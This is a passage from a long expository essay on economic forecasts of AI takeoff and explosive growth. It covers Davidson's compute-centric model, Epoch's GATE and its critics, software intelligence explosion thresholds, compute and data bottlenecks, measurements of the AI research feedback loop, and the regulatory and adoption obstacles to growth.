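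Even so, the reviewer saw a good chance of a faster and earlier takeoff, because a new technique might bring full automation within a few years. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Such a jump doesn't fit a model in which algorithms improve smoothly. The reviewer also asked Davidson to switch on a feature that let AI make up for less training by thinking for longer. In Davidson's best-guess case, this feature brings full automation forward by about five years.

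In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Trent Kannegieter published five arguments for later dates, with Davidson's encouragement. He doesn't present himself as an economist either. The outside criticism therefore dealt mainly with AI, which is reasonable because the inputs about AI matter most. But nobody with expertise in growth theory publicly checked the treatment of investment.

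### GATE and investment that looks ahead

Epoch programmed Davidson's simulation and published its own model, *GATE*, two years later. In *GATE*, as in Davidson's model, computing power drives automation, which drives output. *GATE* also uses his idea of the gap, but it replaces his investment rules. Erdil, Besiroglu and the economist Andrei Potlogea helped develop it.

In GATE, a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy, chooses how much to invest. The planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to make consumption as valuable as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the future exactly, so if AI will be able to do most work in ten years, it can be worthwhile to start building chip factories now. In Davidson's model, by contrast, investors wait until AI can automate 6% of tasks.

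The stock of effective compute, C, changes each year by

C × s − d × C + I × H × S

where s is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, d is the share of chips that wear out or become obsolete, I is spending on chips at their normal price, H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of chips provides, and S is algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms therefore make every existing chip more useful, while better chips help only once people buy them. Epoch cites a figure of about 30% a year for d, so much of the spending goes on replacements.

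Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand quickly. They represent shortages of specialised equipment and the two years or so that it takes to build a chip factory. If x is the year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock, the bill is the normal cost of the existing stock multiplied by

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (a × χ)

where a and χ set how fast costs rise. Epoch considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, buying 10% of the stock costs about 10% more than normal. Buying as much as the whole stock costs 2.3 times the normal price, and buying twice as much costs 4.3 times. A planner who sees the boom coming therefore spreads the purchases over several years.

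Once automation starts to rise, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Suppose machines do 10% of tasks at first, full automation needs 10^36 operations, and the rise from one to the other spans four factors of ten. The share stays at 10% up to 10^32 operations, then reaches 55% at 10^34 and 100% at 10^36. As in Davidson's model, using more computing power to answer can replace some training. In one of Epoch's examples, using 100 times as much to answer has the same effect as a training run ten times as large.

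Potlogea and his colleague Anson Ho set out the main results in a newsletter article, *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). They wrote that growth surges more easily in GATE than they had expected and that the model supports much larger investment in AI. They contrasted explosive growth with the forecast of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

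### Economists on GATE

Unlike Davidson's 2023 model, GATE has drawn detailed public comments from economists. Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch published, said he would recommend the paper to a general economics journal or a leading macroeconomics journal after revisions. He particularly liked the paper's distinction between better algorithms, which improve all existing chips, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. He also praised its attention to physical limits and bottlenecks, which he thought many technology leaders ignored.

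He objected to describing AI as labour that people can accumulate. An AI worker is a program that someone switches on for a task and then off, so the things that accumulate are algorithms, software and specialised chips. Korinek had made a similar point about the 2021 report. This rewording doesn't alter the calculation, because growth depends on whether people can build more of these inputs.

Golub was more worried about the fixed elasticity between tasks. An AI system might begin by doing routine work, which makes experienced staff more valuable, and later become good enough to supervise or replace them. He thought many of GATE's predictions might not hold if the elasticity changed over time. He also wanted Epoch to study taxes, subsidies and other influences that make real investment differ from the planner's. Companies don't receive all the benefits of their research or bear all its risks,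 so it isn't obvious whether they invest too little or too much.

The economists Seth Benzell of Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin of Boston University discussed the model on their podcast soon after its release. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they reported that the default settings gave 23% growth in world output in 2027. Both put the chance of this at about one in a thousand. They thought AI might advance very quickly, but didn't believe the whole economy could reorganise in two years.

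Benzell then entered the most pessimistic values the website would accept, including a requirement of 10^41 operations for full automation. The model still gave 10% growth in 2030. This is a serious problem for a tool for exploring different futures, because users couldn't produce one in which growth stays ordinary for the next decade.

Benzell also objected to the planner's saving decisions. Full automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change total saving by running deficits. He had told Besiroglu a year earlier to let users set the saving rate. That would make the model easier to understand but remove the planner's ability to respond to the future, which is GATE's main improvement on Davidson's model.

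The two economists thought GATE was too cautious in one respect, because it leaves out AI inventions that would make the rest of the economy more productive. For example, it excludes the gain from a factory using AI to cut its heating bill. They concluded that the model was unreliable for prediction but useful for discussion between economists and technologists, since it makes the assumptions of both groups explicit.

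Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, by contrast thought the model's takeoff was too slow. In his review for Epoch, he wrote that even the 95th-percentile scenario on the website was much less aggressive than his own median. He thought the model in effect ignored AI that works faster or better than any person, though he said that he had little background in the relevant economics. Greenblatt was considering how fast AI would improve, while the two podcasters were considering how fast output would follow.

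### The forecasts in October 2026

AI cannot yet automate all cognitive work in Davidson's sense. This contradicts only his fastest simulations, since he gave full automation a 1% chance by late 2025 and a 10% chance by 2029. Even with the lower requirement, the chance by 2027 was only 10%. The dates therefore provide very little evidence so far about whether the model is right.

Training runs have grown faster than Davidson assumed. When he wrote the report, the largest had used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Benzell put the largest runs of 2025 at around 10^27, an increase of about 2.5 orders of magnitude in roughly three years, or more than 0.8 a year. Davidson had expected only about 0.7 a year after the world recognized AI's importance, including gains from better algorithms. Benzell's figure is rough, but even if the largest runs were a third that size, growth including better algorithms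 would still exceed Davidson's rate.

If algorithms have doubled in efficiency every year since 2020, a training run of 10^27 operations in 2025 had an effective compute of about 3 × 10^28. On Davidson's best-guess scale, that is 3.5 orders of magnitude below the level at which AI could perform 20% of tasks, the start of takeoff. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he estimated that effective compute had grown by about one order of magnitude a year over the previous decade. At that pace, AI would reach 20% of tasks around 2029. He estimated that growth would be 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once developers could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, and at that pace AI would reach 20% around 2034. Both dates are years earlier than in his best-guess simulation, which reached 20% in about 2039.

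Davidson acknowledged that nobody could readily measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, so people who agree about what AI can do in 2026 could still disagree about whether it has reached 20% and takeoff has begun. The reviewer's doubt about smooth progress also seems stronger now, because developers have since built models that reason at length before answering. Davidson's central estimate that AI would take three years to go from 20% to 100% remains untested unless AI has already passed 20%.

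GATE's default forecast will be easier to check. World output would have to grow by 23% in 2027, about seven times its recent rate.

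## Whether automated research outruns diminishing returns

In Davidson's 2023 simulation, AI that helped with research and production shortened takeoff from twelve years to five. The size of that reduction depends on how fast research gets harder. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Davidson and several economists have since studied a simpler case, in which AI does all the research on AI software while the number of computer chips stays fixed. If progress keeps speeding up under those conditions, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

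### The threshold

The result depends on r, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). Suppose r is 1 and developers have put 100 researcher-years into AI software. Another 100 would double the software's efficiency, and the doubling after that would take 200. In general, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

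When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so with twice the researchers it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. At r = 1 the two effects cancel, and each doubling takes as long as the one before.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, with twice as many AI researchers |
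|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times |

If r = 1.2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about three years, or about nine times the length of the first. But the acceleration is gradual at first. After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times as efficient, and the eleventh doubling still takes about a third as long as the first. At r = 0.7, the eleventh doubling takes about 20 times as long as the first.

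In the idea equation, r is 1/(1−φ) if twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If they partly duplicate each other's work, so that research counts only as R^λ with λ below 1, r becomes λ/(1−φ). The threshold is still 1, but doubling times change more slowly. With λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the one before at r = 1.2, instead of 0.89, and 1.16 times as long at r = 0.7, instead of 1.35.

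This is a stricter condition than the one in Davidson's 2021 report, where the economy could accelerate with an r of only one third because output also went into building more machines and AI workers. An r of one third isn't enough when the stock of chips is fixed.

### Estimates of r

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the standard evidence on diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the amount of research in several industries with how fast technology improved. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, their estimate of 1−φ implies an r of about one third. If AI research had the same r, each doubling would take four times as long as the last, and a software explosion would be impossible.

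Chips did much better than the average, however. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, which puts r for chips near 5. So ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1, and a lot depends on which industry AI software resembles.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models stylised. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) had also argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden published *How quick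 and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which notes that it and the March paper both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence about r.

A cruder method shows how uncertain r is. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of both in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Tom Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and most of his co-authors are at American universities. The team assumes that research effort has roughly tripled each year, since staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Their collected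 estimates of efficiency growth vary far more, because each study measures a different part of AI development.

| Estimate of yearly improvement in AI algorithms | Improvement | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small scale | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Initial training, largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Initial training, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
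| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The range covers outcomes from a rapid fade to a rapid explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use the middle figure, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The numerator is also uncertain, because researchers usually infer progress in algorithms from the part of an AI system's improvement that more computing power doesn't explain. Errors in the estimates of computing power therefore carry over into r.

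### Experiments and time

Ben Jones had raised a different objection in his 2021 review. He argued that new theories require new facts, because infinitely many theories fit any given set of evidence. If gathering facts takes time, then time itself becomes a bottleneck. For example, if an AI decided it needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, people would have to wait a long time for the result.

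A minimum waiting time limits the speed of progress but does not stop it. Suppose r is 1.2, so that doubling times shrink, but the experiments needed for each doubling take at least three months. Technology would accelerate until it was improving 16-fold a year, then continue at that pace. The formula would no longer give an infinite result, but progress would still be very fast. If the minimum were ten years, as it might be for a collider, technology would improve by only about 7% a year.

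The objection is stronger for physics or medicine than for AI software, where most experiments run on computers. In a summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI developers might keep shortening both. Jones was writing about science and technology in general, and his point still holds for the wider economy.

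Jones also wrote in 2021 that he didn't see machine learning coming anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions, and that this would probably need big advances in a different kind of AI. That part of his review is out of date. Cunningham and colleagues report an assessment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. On well-defined optimisation problems, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. They still do poorly at complex debugging, and researchers who had AI attempt whole research projects found weaknesses in its judgement and execution.

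Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Even so, machine learning is now doing work that Jones expected to require something other than machine learning. His argument about experiments doesn't depend on that forecast, and if anything it matters more now, because when thinking is abundant, research is limited by whatever else it needs.

### Whether more researchers can replace more computing power

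Besides thinking, AI research mainly needs computing power for experiments. If better-designed experiments can make up for a shortage of computing power, a growing number of automated researchers will keep speeding up progress. Otherwise, they will eventually lack the computing power to test their ideas.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what an explosion requires at different elasticities between researchers and computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r must exceed 2. If it is below 1, φ must exceed 1, meaning progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers. They find that implausible, so on their account an elasticity below 1 all but rules out an explosion on fixed hardware.

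They estimated the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, this would suggest that computing power and labor are easy to substitute for each other. Regressing computing power per employee on relative prices gives the elasticity directly.

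| | Computing power as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error from simulation | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Observations | 27 | 27 |
| Implication | Good substitutes | Close to perfect complements |

The second version measures research computing power by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the company's largest models. Computing power got cheaper, but those models grew so quickly that the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity is below zero, which is impossible in the theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

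Neither result is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on it for every three on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing power went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The problem is worse in the second version, because a constant ratio means that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Its near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) does not make it more credible, because the same figures for training runs appear on both sides of the equation.

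The disagreement is about whether small experiments are informative enough. Eth and Davidson's point about efficiency applies if researchers can learn what they need from models of a given ability, which get cheaper to train as algorithms improve. It applies less if researchers have to test every advance on the latest and largest models. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms make the experiment and the frontier model more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of full-scale experiments researchers can run doesn't change.

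### Data, and algorithms that need scale

Davidson's 2023 simulation left out the supply of training data. In September 2026 he addressed it in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, arguing that a shortage would slow the feedback but not stop it from accelerating.

He answers in part that progress in software means getting the same ability from less data as well as less computing power, so the loop doesn't need ever more data. He concedes that improving the quality of data will get harder. Today companies pay experts to demonstrate their work, or build training exercises from software that people have already written. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. It will also invent techniques that nobody has written about. Present models learned the standard designs from millions of articles and programs,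 and they would learn much less about a new design from a handful of AI-written papers.

Davidson thinks these handicaps make every step harder by about the same amount. If each doubling took 50% longer than he had expected, each would still take 0.89 times as long as the one before. This is correct for a constant handicap, but with r = 1.2, doubling times would stop shrinking if a growing handicap made each step just 13% longer relative to the last, on top of the diminishing returns already in r. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, such as that no new technique will ever come with a human literature, but he has no measurements.

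Davidson expects AI in the data centre to invent a method of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Developers could then collect enough examples for most jobs within a few months. He supports this with cases where one learning method worked in very different fields, such as the program that mastered both chess and Go. This is a reasonable argument that such a method would transfer to new work, but he assumes that the AI will find one. He also thinks data shortages might delay the automation of AI research itself.

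Davidson's most important concession is that a software explosion could very plausibly be blocked if training runs stopped growing in computing power. Some advances in algorithms are worth more in larger training runs, as the unsigned review of his 2023 report had pointed out. He writes that without this growth progress might be half as fast, which would halve r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 1.2 to 1.9, would then fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, all below the threshold.

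Cunningham and colleagues give the reason in an appendix. Researchers usually equate an AI system's ability with its effective compute, A × T, where A is the efficiency of its algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If ability instead equals min(A, T) × T, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. They credit a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues with showing conclusively that past progress favoured large training runs, which is why the table above has separate rates for small and large scale. They also offer a less discouraging explanation, which is that companies expected more computing power every year and so had reason to look for algorithms that would use it. With fixed hardware they might look for different algorithms, but nobody has tested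 how many they would find.

### Several technologies at once

All of this concerns software alone. AI could also design better chips, and a richer economy could buy more of them. In Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (March 2025), Davidson and two colleagues gave roughly a 50% chance that the software feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. They had not yet published the mathematics behind these judgements.

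In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Houlden, Korinek and the economist Basil Halperin model a network of technologies in which research or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Each technology follows a familiar semi-endogenous equation with diminishing returns, but also benefits from progress in the others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that making software 1% better raises the yearly gain in software by 0.9% and the yearly gain in chip technology by 0.2%. Suppose also that making chips 1% better raises the yearly gain in chips by 0.8% and the yearly gain in software by 0.2%. If each technology's progress depended only on its own improvements, its percentage growth rate would fall over time, because 0.9 and 0.8 are both below 1.

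If software becomes permanently 1% better, chips end up better by 0.2/(1 − 0.8), or 1%. That improvement in chips then makes software better by 0.2/(1 − 0.9), or 2%. The initial 1% improvement in software has led to a further 2%, so growth accelerates, even though neither technology's growth would accelerate on its own. If the two cross-effects were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the initial 1% would lead to only a further 0.5%, and growth would fade.

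With more than two technologies, the effects go into a table with a row and a column for each. The general condition for explosive growth is that the table's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which each pass through the network eventually multiplies an improvement, exceeds 1. In the example it is about 1.06. Research sectors can be connected directly, as when better software helps to design chips, or through money, as when higher output pays for more research and equipment. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

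The authors also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, output reaches infinity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of work in the other sectors. The 5% is strikingly low, but fully automating software research is very demanding. Nobody has done that yet, and the six years start only when someone does. The uncertainty about r also affects the calibration, and the trends come from a period when companies were increasing their computing power several-fold a year.

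The network weakens the economists' objection about a single missing input. A fixed supply of chips would severely limit software research, but the supply is fixed only if nobody builds more. Relying on new chips slows the process, though, because the feedback loop through chip production can't run faster than people can build chip factories.

### How fast automation has to spread

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that bottlenecks between tasks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The speed required depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model that clarifies this by separating gains in AI efficiency, which provide more research from the same chips, from gains in capability, which also shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do.

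If the tasks are complements, efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping, because the human part of the work limits total research. The task formula from Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones can then be used to work out how fast automation must proceed. Once AI is plentiful, total research is proportional to the human share of tasks raised to the power −1/(1−σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For growth to accelerate, each doubling of technology must multiply total research by more than 2^(1/r), which is 1.78 at r = 1.2 without duplication.

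| Elasticity between research tasks | Share of the remaining human tasks that AI must take over with each doubling of technology |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.67 | 17% |

If software efficiency triples each year, it doubles about 1.6 times a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI would then have to take over about 37% of the remaining human research tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti measured a rate of 1.7% a year for American private business. AI research may well be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, because it is all done on computers and the people doing it want to automate it. But the required pace is about twenty times the historical one, and AI would have to keep it up through the last tasks, which are the hardest to automate.

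The October model is also incomplete. It covers only when AI thinking can replace human thinking, and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the feedback from AI progress to AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. AI doesn't have to do all the research for this to happen, but improvements in AI must increase research output enough to keep progress accelerating.

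In their model, acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

r × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in AI capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency)

They take r as 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The relation between past scores and computing power gives about 6.5 for the third quantity, so the second quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Two successive models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, are one point apart.

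To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point. Multiplying this through gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what it would need.

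This is the best attempt so far to quantify the feedback, but the conclusion could easily change in either direction. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and the authors think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be worth only about 4% a point. Engineers' time is also just one part of research, so the gain for research as a whole should be smaller than the gain for engineers.

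On the other side, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the authors think the gain per point is rising. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each would have been worth 19%, above the threshold. The choice of r matters as much. The estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, combined with research effort still tripling, would put r at 2.1 and the loop's strength at about 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That probably overstates r, because research effort seems to have grown faster lately, and faster growth in effort means a lower r for any given rate of progress. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

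The finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is plausible, but it rests on a staff survey and an uncertain value of r. Other published estimates of r range from less than half that value to twice it. Companies could narrow this range a good deal by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the AI share.

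Their calculation also leaves out the economic loops, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. They omitted these mainly for simplicity and because they expect the larger ones to be slower. The fuller version of the model adds the loops' contributions together, so with the core loop at 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. They note that such loops already operate inside AI companies as revenue grows, though the effect on the whole economy is small.

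Acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose running an AI system involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. Even if AI cuts the second process's use to zero, total efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the first. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, as in making existing models run faster, and smaller gains where each test takes many, as in designing new kinds of model.

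For the same reason, they think AI's abilities could improve at an accelerating rate in AI research but not in most other work. A model might become very good at optimising code while learning little about running a warehouse, because it lacks the data to learn from. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields advanced slowly, and growth in economic output might not accelerate at all.

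## Adoption, politics and physical investment

Even if AI does most research, output will grow only as fast as firms install new equipment, workers and owners accept the change, and countries adopt the technology. Ben Jones raised these problems in his 2021 review of Davidson's report, alongside his argument about bottlenecks.

At 30% growth, productivity doubles about every two and a half years, and Jones thought each doubling would almost surely need new capital equipment. The move from horses to aircraft replaced stables and coach drivers with airports, supply chains and trained pilots. An economy 1,000 times as productive might need a change at least as large, such as underground trains that cross the United States in a minute. Even if engineers knew how to build them, the adjustment costs of digging the tunnels and writing off the aircraft would be high.

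Writing off old equipment may be a much smaller problem than building new equipment. If the capital stock keeps pace with output, it grows to nearly 14 times its original size after ten years of 30% annual growth. Even if nobody scraps any of the original equipment, it then makes up only 7% of the total, and the other 93% has to be built within those ten years.

Airlines and pilots would lose money from such a change, and Jones expected people in their position to try to block it. Governments already struggle to deal with displaced workers at ordinary growth rates. Jones also doubted that governments would quickly replace their own employees, many of whom belong to powerful unions.

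Inventing a technology also does not ensure that people will use it. According to Jones, most people live in countries where consumption per person is 5 to 20 times lower than at the frontier, or even 100 times lower, although better technology already exists. He attributed much of this gap to bad government.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson looked for ways to raise output greatly without rebuilding the economy. He put average world output per person at about $10,000 a year, but some people consume more than $1 million. If AI let everyone live like them, world output would rise 100-fold, which over 18 years would mean annual growth of 30%. He thought this would need little new infrastructure.

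That is hard to believe. People who spend $1 million a year have large houses and fly often, and providing the same for eight billion people would require an enormous amount of construction. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a more careful version of the argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, claiming only that it would need no new technology, given enough resources.

Jones thought this suggestion changed the subject from growth in the most advanced economies to catch-up by the rest. Davidson needed development economics, which studies why countries fail to adopt technology that others already use, but his report contained none. Inequality within rich countries raised the same difficulty, since AI would have to change whatever keeps some Americans poor. Jones granted that faster growth would be more achievable if AI could somehow solve the problems that hold poor countries back.

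Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skills, which AI could supply. He argued that skilled people who move to poor countries typically earn almost as much there as in rich ones, so more skilled labour should raise incomes considerably. But some of these people work for foreign employers, who have to match what they could earn at home, so their salaries may be a poor guide to how much local firms would gain from more skilled staff. Skills could explain part of the income gap, but Jones's objection still holds for the rest.

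The AI experts in medicine and law that Davidson imagined would also need little new infrastructure, because people could use them through equipment they already own. If the law required a qualified person, AI might do most of the work while a professional gave formal approval. The gain would then depend on how long approval takes. If checking a case took a tenth of the time a doctor now spends on it, the doctor could handle ten times as many patients, but if it took half the time, only twice as many. Jones expected doctors and lawyers to resist being displaced, and the rules on checking would give them an obvious way to do it.

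Davidson agreed that politics could delay growth significantly, but he didn't think politics could prevent it permanently. If one region allowed AI and robots to automate its economy, its output would grow explosively. Other regions would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy. Suppose a region with 1% of world output grows by 40% a year while the rest grows by 3%. Its output would match that of the rest of the world after 15 years, and world growth would pass 30% after about 18.

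This works only if the region can obtain what it needs. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu noted that one company makes the lithography machines used to produce advanced chips, and that basically one company fabricates the chips. Governments that controlled those firms could stop a small region from automating, but would find it much harder to stop the United States or China. Rivalry would also push large countries towards automation. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance.

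### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to quantify these obstacles. Open Philanthropy supported their work, which they presented in the 2023 version as building on Davidson's analysis and revised in July 2024. Their definition of explosive growth is slightly stricter than his. Output has to exceed its previous peak by 30% in a year, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

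They found three ways in which AI could cause such growth:

- AI could do research as well as production, which would restore the ideas feedback loop. They considered this the strongest argument.
- The number of AI workers could grow very fast even if technology stood still.
- Automating most tasks within a couple of decades could raise output so much that growth would be explosive for a time, even if people kept some tasks for good. They trusted this argument least.

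They set nine objections against these and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth once AI could replace most human labour.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation limits the training or use of AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% |
| Automation proceeds slowly | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control for firms to use widely | 10–33% |
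| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research gets harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People insist on goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit output | 1–10% |

They concluded that explosive growth this century was about as likely as not (33–66% on their scale) if such AI arrives. They thought high confidence either way was unwarranted, but called any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, their own summary, puts the odds at perhaps slightly better than even.

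If the nine objections were independent, these estimates would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them held, or about 24% using the middle of each range. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated, because very capable AI would help people get round many obstacles at once. Correlation raises the chance that none holds. For example, when two obstacles each have a 20% chance of blocking growth, the chance that neither does is 64% if they are independent and 80% if they always occur together. But Erdil and Besiroglu don't estimate how strong the correlation is, so their overall figure depends on judgement as much as on the nine assessments.

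Whether unreliable AI would prevent explosive growth also depends on speed. If people had to keep supervising a quarter of all tasks, and tasks were hard to substitute for one another, it is quite plausible, according to the review, that growth would not become explosive. But in the review's discussion of human-made goods, output still rises about eightfold with the same numbers. That rise would be explosive if it happened within eight years, but not if it took twenty.

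### Regulation

The review considers rules that would restrict very large training runs, require human supervision when AI does certain work, such as in courts and hospitals, or keep data from developers through intellectual property law. Erdil and Besiroglu thought limits on runs above roughly 10^27 operations would be enforceable for some time, because such runs need large data centres. Benzell estimates that the largest runs reached about that size in 2025.

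Enforcement gets harder as training gets cheaper. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu estimated that the cost falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and regulators would have to watch a very large number of people.

But replacing the workforce also takes a lot of computing power after training. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Running billions would require data centres that are easy to find, however cheap training became. A hospital regulator can also enforce a rule about who treats patients without monitoring computers.

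People who expect regulation to succeed often cite nuclear power, which many governments restricted despite its benefits. Besiroglu replied that those benefits were much smaller than AI's would be. Energy accounts for about 5% of worldwide payments for inputs to production, compared with 65–70% for labour, and halving its price would less than double its use. The review therefore compares AI to nuclear weapons, since governments want them for security and arms control has only partly stopped their spread.

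Erdil and Besiroglu also cite Britain's attempt to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting certain machines. Besiroglu said on Hear This Idea that six government departments took part. Workers left anyway, smugglers took out machines and blueprints, and officials forgot to ban the tools used to make the machines. Britain eventually repealed the bans.

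This is good evidence that useful technology is hard to confine to one country. It is weaker evidence about the resistance Jones had in mind, because Britain was trying to keep the machines for its own factories, not to stop factories from using them. A profession that controls its own licences is better placed to block a technology than customs officers are to stop blueprints from being smuggled abroad.

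Besiroglu expected regulation to delay explosive growth by years rather than prevent it. If governments did stop it, he thought they would most likely do so early, by banning large training runs before anyone had seen how much AI could do for the economy. A delay alone would postpone the boom without slowing it. To keep growth below 30% a year, regulation would have to spread the gains over a longer period. A 100-fold rise in output averages 30% a year if it takes 17.5 years, 12% if it takes 40 and 6% if it takes 80.

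### Land and energy

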